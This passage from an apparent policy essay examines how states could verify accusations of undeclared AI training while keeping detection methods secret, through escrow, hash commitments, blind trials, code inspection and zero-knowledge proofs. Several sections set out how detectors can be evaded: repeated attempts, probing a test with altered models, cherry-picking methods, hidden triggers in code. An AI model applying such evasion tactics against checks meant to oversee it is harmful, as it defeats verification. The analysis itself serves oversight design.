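| Anyone can submit unlimited material | Alter a fake until it passes | A public website that checks any model |
| Anyone can read the design, but not run the detector | Build a similar one, given enough skill and data | Publishing the principle |
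| Approved users can submit limited material | Steal a user's account | A service for selected foreign laboratories |
| Nobody outside the organisation knows of it | Evade it only by luck | Complete secrecy |

They calculate that an evader can beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by trying about 1,000 variations of a fake. Limiting the number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. If each variation has an independent 0.1% chance of passing, an evader has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 1,000 attempts, but only a 2% chance in 20. An evader who learns from each failure would do better.

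Leibowicz and colleagues suggest keeping the strongest detectors for a few trusted organisations and the most serious cases. Journalists and campaigners would get weaker versions through a service that monitors and limits use. They also recommend using the best detectors sparingly, since an evader learns something from every use. The evader learns more when a platform removes a video at once than when it acts later without identifying the video. But they acknowledge that people may trust a claim of fakery less if nobody explains how the fake was detected.

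They also report a result that should worry anyone who relies on a secret detector, because a detector tested only by its owner may be inaccurate. In a competition run by Facebook, one entry ranked first on test videos the company had made, with about 83% accuracy. On videos from real users, it fell to 905th place with about 57% accuracy, little better than chance, even though nobody had designed those videos to fool it.

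Organisations have since chosen different levels of access. In 2024, OpenAI offered a detector for its own DALL-E 3 images to selected research laboratories and journalism nonprofits. Google gave early testers a tool for finding its SynthID watermark in May 2025, and that November it let anyone use its Gemini app to check images for the watermark. TrueMedia, a nonprofit that had offered journalists a free detector during the 2024 elections, released its code when it closed in January 2025. These choices would make a useful natural experiment, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of how much each one weakened detection.

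### The accused state as an audience

Graded access works best when the people who need convincing are not the ones who would misuse the detector. With deepfakes, journalists need to know whether a video is fake, and most people who make fakes have too few resources to get around the restrictions. Leibowicz and colleagues accept that restrictions would not stop a government with good researchers and spies. When state A accuses state B of undeclared training, B is such a government, and it also has the best claim to see the method because it has to answer the charge.

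A could show the method only to undecided states, but some of them may be B's friends. Software companies have a similar problem. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, so a warning to a Chinese company can also reach the Chinese state. In 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving companies in its early-warning programme code that demonstrates how a flaw works if they were in countries with such reporting rules. Those companies now get a general description when the fix comes out.

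B could still defend itself without the code if it could submit models whose training history is known and learn only whether the test flagged them. Suppose B submits 20 models that should not be flagged. If the test wrongly flags 30% of such models, B is almost certain to expose at least one error. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 18%, so a good method would usually pass.

But B could submit altered versions of a model that had undergone undeclared training, claim that they had not, and use the results to learn how to evade detection. If each version had a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 would pass. A could accept only models that B had already released or whose history outsiders could confirm, though B may have few of those. B would also have to trust whoever ran the test to report the results honestly.

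### The cost of waiting

If state A accuses state B in March and promises to publish its detection method the following March, other states cannot check the method for a year. B can use the undeclared model throughout that time, and may have replaced it by the time anyone acts. If B is innocent, it spends the year under suspicion with no good way to answer. Sports authorities have accepted such delays, even though they hurt clean athletes, some of whom received their London 2012 Olympic medals up to ten years late.

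A can avoid some of this by saying nothing until it is ready to share the method. USADA waited about four months after the first call, and by then it had positive samples and a test that other laboratories could use. Silence also avoids alerting B, which might then destroy records, but A can't ask for sanctions or inspections while it stays silent.

If A accuses B early, other states have to trust its promise to publish the method later. Once A has won sanctions, it might see no reason to give up the method, and it would have even more reason to keep it secret if its analysts found a flaw in it during the year. The agreement could make the sanctions temporary and end them if A missed the deadline for publication. Without a deadline, A could put off publication to hide a mistake. A could also publish a commitment with the accusation, which is a short code that later proves the published method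 is the one it used at the time.

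## Escrowed methods and blind trials

Even with a commitment, other states have to wait to see A's method. Escrow can shorten the wait. A deposits the method with a third party, which may use or reveal it only under agreed conditions. The third party can measure how often the method makes mistakes and run it on B's model, so other states don't have to rely on A's word for either result.

The procedure could have five steps:

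1. A deposits everything someone would need to run the test, including the code, the threshold, the reference models and any secret questions. It also publishes a commitment to the whole package.
2. The escrow body checks that the package matches the commitment and installs it on computers with no outside connection.
3. The body runs the method on models whose true history only the trial's organisers know, and publishes how many it flagged rightly and wrongly.
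4. When A accuses B, the body confirms with several states that it has the right copy of B's model, runs the method on it and announces the result.
5. Agreed conditions decide who may see the method afterwards, and when.

For step 5, the agreement might let inspectors acceptable to B read the code within 60 days of an accusation. It might also make the method public after five years, or sooner if A replaces it.

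A should deposit its method before B releases the model. Otherwise, A could look at B's score first and then choose a threshold just below it.

Arms control researchers have proposed something similar for military secrets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a system in which a state commits at the outset to a full list of its sensitive sites and weapons, then reveals the entries gradually as inspections and diplomacy advance. The idea goes back at least to 1990, when the American physicist Richard Garwin suggested commitments for declaring NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). Inspectors can check a declaration by visiting the site, but someone has to test a detection method to find out whether it works.

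### How a commitment works

The usual way to make a commitment is with a hash function. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one character of the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A publishes

c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, m is the package, r is a long random number and ‖ means joining the two. When someone later reveals r and m, anyone can recompute c and see whether it matches.

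The random number r prevents B from working out the package's contents by guessing. Suppose B has obtained A's code and lacks only the threshold, which A set between 0 and 1 to two decimal places. Without r, B could hash all 101 possible versions of the package and see which one gives the published hash.

A match proves that A did not change the method, but not that the method is sound. If Ko Suk-hyun had committed to his comparison of Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air before he ran it, the 96.8% figure would have been just as misleading. A could also publish commitments to 20 different thresholds and later reveal only the one that suits its accusation. The escrow body can prevent this by accepting only one version at a time and publishing the date of each deposit.

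### Measuring a hidden method

A blind trial tests a method on models whose training history the organisers know but the analysts do not. The organisers can then count the method's errors without knowing how it works.

Suppose the method flags none of 60 innocent models. If it really flagged 5% of such models, the chance of this result would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or just under 5%. The organisers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below about 5%. More generally, when a method flags none of n innocent models, the upper limit is

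1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The organisers need about 300 innocent models and no false flags to bring the upper limit on the false-flag rate down to 1%. With one false flag, they would need about 470 models. A single false flag among 60 models would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

In the Bayes's rule example, an accusation based on a hidden method left the observer 43% sure of a violation. If the escrow body runs the test itself and the trial puts an upper limit of 5% on the chance of a false accusation, the observer can be about 82% sure. A government that wants to be 90% sure needs a limit of 2.5%, which requires a trial with about 120 innocent models.

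The trial also needs models with known violations, because a method that never flags anything would pass a trial without them. If the method catches 32 of 40 such models, its detection rate is probably between about 64% and 91%. An outside team should prepare these models and try to hide the violations, since A might make the violations too easy to detect.

A could also try to pass by submitting many versions of its method. A method that wrongly flags 5% of innocent models has a 4.6% chance of making no errors in a trial of 60 innocent models. If A submitted 20 equally poor versions, each tested on fresh models, at least one would pass about 61% of the time. The escrow body should therefore publish every attempt, including the failures.

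Deliberate fraud is harder to guard against. A could hide an instruction in the software to flag anything made by B's developers, and a trial without any of their models would not reveal it. The organisers can include some of B's innocent models, but the instruction might apply only to models released after a certain date. Someone would have to read the code to rule that out.

### Where the trial models could come from

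The formula assumes that the results are independent. Sixty models might come from only 12 families, with five close variants in each. If the method treats all five variants alike, the trial has produced only 12 independent results, and the limit rises from 5% to about 22%. Large public catalogues therefore contain fewer useful models than they appear to. Of the 1,159 models in the VAIL catalogue that Chang and colleagues used, about 15% belonged to the Qwen family.

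Comparing models in pairs does not solve the problem. Twenty-five unrelated models form 300 pairs, but one unusual model appears in 24 of them and could cause a false match in all 24.

Another drawback of public models is that A has probably used them to develop its method. A genuinely blind trial needs models that A has never seen. Training 300 new frontier models would be far too expensive. Even 300 models like Solar Open, each trained on 480 chips for three months, would need 144,000 chips if trained at the same time.

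Small models take much less computation to train. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training all 300 would take less than 3% of the computation that Upstage planned for Solar Open.

Small models can stand in for frontier models if the rate of false flags doesn't change with model size or length of training. It might change, because Tang and colleagues found that training makes unrelated models more alike, and much longer training could push their scores closer to the threshold. The organisers could train groups of models at several sizes and see whether the scores of unrelated models rise. If the scores stay flat from 1 billion to 30 billion weights, small models are reasonable substitutes, though scores could still jump at larger sizes. A check on 20 frontier models that produced no false flags would show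 only that the rate at that size is at most about 14%.

The agreement itself could supply some larger models, because states would declare their big training runs and inspectors would have verified the records of some of them. Developers could also lend the escrow body abandoned models and older versions that they never released. But unreleased weights may be worth more to a developer than the forensic method is to A, so developers would want at least as much protection for them.

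### The chemical weapons laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has run blind trials of laboratories in rival states since the 1990s. It sends real samples only to laboratories that keep passing these proficiency tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 such laboratories in 24 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Four were temporarily suspended.

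For each test, one laboratory prepares samples containing chemicals that the participants have to identify, and another helps evaluate the answers. In one earlier test, participants received six samples and had 15 days to report, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW (2025) uses these grades:

| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
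| A | Identified every added chemical, with enough supporting data |
| B | Missed one |
| C | Identified more than it missed |
| D | Identified fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there |

A laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, on its last three tests. It must normally take a test every year, and its quality controls need outside accreditation. A false positive harms a laboratory's standing much more than a single miss does, and it would be sensible to apply the same rule in AI forensics.

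In the test that ended in March 2026, 12 of the 25 regular participants earned an A, eight a B, three a C, two a D and none an F (OPCW, 2026). A Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because it had not supplied enough data for any of them. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B had also named every chemical but documented one poorly.

These rules would be a problem for A, which wants credit for correct answers while hiding how it got them. The OPCW tests how well laboratories use methods that are largely public. The *Blue Book*, a collection of recommended procedures coordinated by the Finnish institute VERIFIN, runs to 1,293 pages in its 2023 edition, and anyone can download it. Chinese and American military laboratories both contributed to it. The OPCW's tests are therefore only weak evidence that rivals would accept a secret method that passed a common examination,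 though they are good evidence that rivals will accept the examination itself.

It is still impressive that they accept the examination. In the test that ended in March 2025, the British defence laboratory Porton Down prepared the samples. Two Russian laboratories took part despite the hostility between the British and Russian governments, and both earned an A.

An escrow body could also copy how the OPCW handles mistakes. Participants discuss the preliminary results and have two weeks to comment. A laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it may take the next test.

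However, these tests are too small to measure a low error rate. If a laboratory completes three tests without a false positive, the same formula rules out only a rate above about 63% per test. The tests can also differ from real cases. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, notes that in the tests of its time, laboratories received samples in pairs and were told which one was the blank. In a real case, the laboratory would receive three unlabelled containers. An AI trial would have a similar fault if the organisers supplied each model's true parent for comparison, because in a real case B's true parent may be unknown.

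A's aim is also closer to working out where a chemical came from, which is harder than identifying it. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), work on how a substance was made and whether samples share a source is held back by a shortage of real incidents, limited reference data and restrictions on sharing sensitive information. The OPCW once added an optional trace sample to its proficiency tests, but few laboratories took part.

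Building a new testing scheme can be slow. The OPCW organised seven exercises and one trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024. It finished a second trial test, on ricin, in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). If an AI scheme took as long, developers would have replaced the models it was designed for many times.

### What inspectors found in source code

A blind trial tests a method without examining how it works, but an escrow body can also let inspectors study the method itself. Some judges have allowed this kind of inspection when defendants challenged breath-test machines and DNA software whose makers considered the source code a trade secret. They let experts read the code but ordered them not to share it.

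In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest, a breath-test machine made by Draeger. One firm reviewed the code for the defendants and another for Draeger. The court learned of a programming error that could produce a wrong result when the machine needed a third breath sample. The court required a correction but accepted the machine as generally reliable.

The Forensic Statistical Tool, a program used by New York City's medical examiner, calculated how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a suspect. In 2016, a federal judge let Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, read its code. He found a function, missing from the published descriptions, that could drop some of the genetic data from the calculation. The medical examiner's office defended the program. In 2017, the judge lifted the order keeping the code secret, and the news organisation ProPublica published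 it.

In both cases, supervised inspection found a real flaw in software that an official laboratory or the police were already using. But the flaws did not show whether the software's results were generally right, and reading code does not produce an error rate. A trial, however, can easily miss a rare fault. If an error affected one case in 1,000, a trial with 300 models would miss it about 74% of the time.

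Inspection also takes a lot of work. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey appeals court ordered access in 2021 to the code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, under a protective order. TrueAllele's developer had said that reading its roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He had an interest in overstating the work, and inspectors can concentrate on the most important parts, but 60 days might be too short to inspect a complicated forensic method.

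### Proving a result without revealing the method

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping some of its inputs secret. A could use one to prove that the method behind its commitment gave the stated score for B's published file. Anyone could check the proof, so other states wouldn't need to trust an escrow body to run the method honestly. They would still need a blind trial to find out whether the method works, because the proof shows only that it was run correctly.

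The trial could also use such proofs. A would publish its commitment, and the organisers would then hand over the models with a commitment to their true histories. After A returned its results, with a proof for each one, the organisers would reveal which models were innocent. Neither side could change its answers after seeing the other's.

Proofs about large models have recently become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, which has more than four times as many weights, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run and costs about 6 cents. But it is not zero-knowledge, so it would not protect A's secrets.

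Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg says it proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights, at about 111 tokens per second on one chip. Each token uses only 16 billion of those weights, which reduces the computation needed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time per chip at around 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-chip server needs to process the text.

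Similar work on training is at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for models of up to 13 billion weights. On the largest model, the parts of the calculation the paper covers took 130.6 seconds to prove for a sample of 512 tokens. If B could prove with little computation how it trained its model, it could answer the charge without opening its records, but the proof would have to cover trillions of tokens, far more than the 512 in this sample.

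A forensic test would take little computing. Two hundred questions of 80 tokens each come to 16,000 tokens, about as many as Solberg's system proved in 253 seconds when it handled four sequences together. At that speed, proofs for 300 trial models of the same size would take about 21 hours on one chip. Hiding A's secrets would add to this, but A could supply many times as much computing.

The harder problem is that these systems prove that a model produced certain text, while A needs proof of a score that a test like TrFP calculates from the model's internal states. FlashProve hides the weights, which B has already published, but A wants to hide its questions. A keyed test should be easier to prove, because only the questions have to stay secret. If the procedure itself is secret, the proof has to cover a hidden program, which generally takes more computation. Nobody appears to have published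 how much computation either kind of forensic proof takes for a model of this size.

Solberg's and Anthropic's systems also prove runs of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A fingerprint might survive this modification well, but its score could change, so the blind trial should include modified versions too.

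Song avoids the modified model by checking randomly chosen parts of the original calculation, but at the default settings the check tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. That may be enough to catch a company that runs a cheaper model to save money, but it would not be enough for A's accusation, because someone falsifying a score might need to change only a few steps.

### Who would hold the method

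Both sides might accept an escrow body that neither controls, such as an international agency like those that already hold intelligence for their members, or a panel with experts from A, B and several other states. But a body with B's experts on it could leak the method to B, and one without them might look like A's ally. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that rival states can physically secure together. The body could run the method on one of these while both sides guarded the building, though Baker and colleagues note that such clusters still have to be built.

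The body could also divide the key that unlocks the deposit among five custodians so that any three can open it. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking its share within a year, the chance that B would collect three is about 0.12%, compared with a 40% chance of a leak when ten states each had a full copy. Real leaks are less independent, since one intelligence service might target all five custodians. Dividing the key protects the method only in storage, because the body has to reassemble the key whenever it runs the test. Any three custodians could also block A's accusation by refusing to cooperate.

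Escrow can be better than secrecy even if the method leaks. In the earlier comparison, secrecy gave a 0.24 chance that a violation would have consequences, and escrow gave 0.45. If the method leaked and detection fell to 50%, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, which is still better than secrecy. If B could easily remove the trace and detection fell to 20%, the chance would be 0.12. In that case, A would still do better with escrow as long as the chance of a leak was below about 64%. These figures depend on the invented acceptance rate of 60% and cover only one violation.

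An expert who inspects the code and then returns to a laboratory in B can leak the method without copying anything, because they will remember which trace it looks for. Court orders work better for breath-test machines because a driver accused of drunkenness can do little with the source code, while B could use A's code to prepare its next model. B could instead choose inspectors from a list of foreign scientists who agree not to work on AI development for some years. These inspectors could tell B whether they found a serious error without describing the method. B would have to accept their judgement, much as a defendant relies on an expert's reading of code.

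State A might also deposit only its weaker methods and keep its best one. This does less harm than it seems to, because the blind trial measures the method that A deposited. If that method catches 50% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant models, other states can rely on those figures whatever other methods A has. A can still use its best method to decide which models to send to the escrow body.

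A could submit only the evidence that counts against B. If ten methods each wrongly flag 1% of innocent models, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags an innocent B is nearly 10%. A could submit that result and leave out the nine that cleared B. An early deposit limits this, because A has to choose the method before it can know the result for B's model. A could deposit all ten in advance, but then the escrow body should run them all and publish every result.

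State A also has little reason to deposit a method that might expose its own violations. If other states can make deposits too, and the escrow body runs every method on everyone's models, state B might deposit one that works well on A's models.
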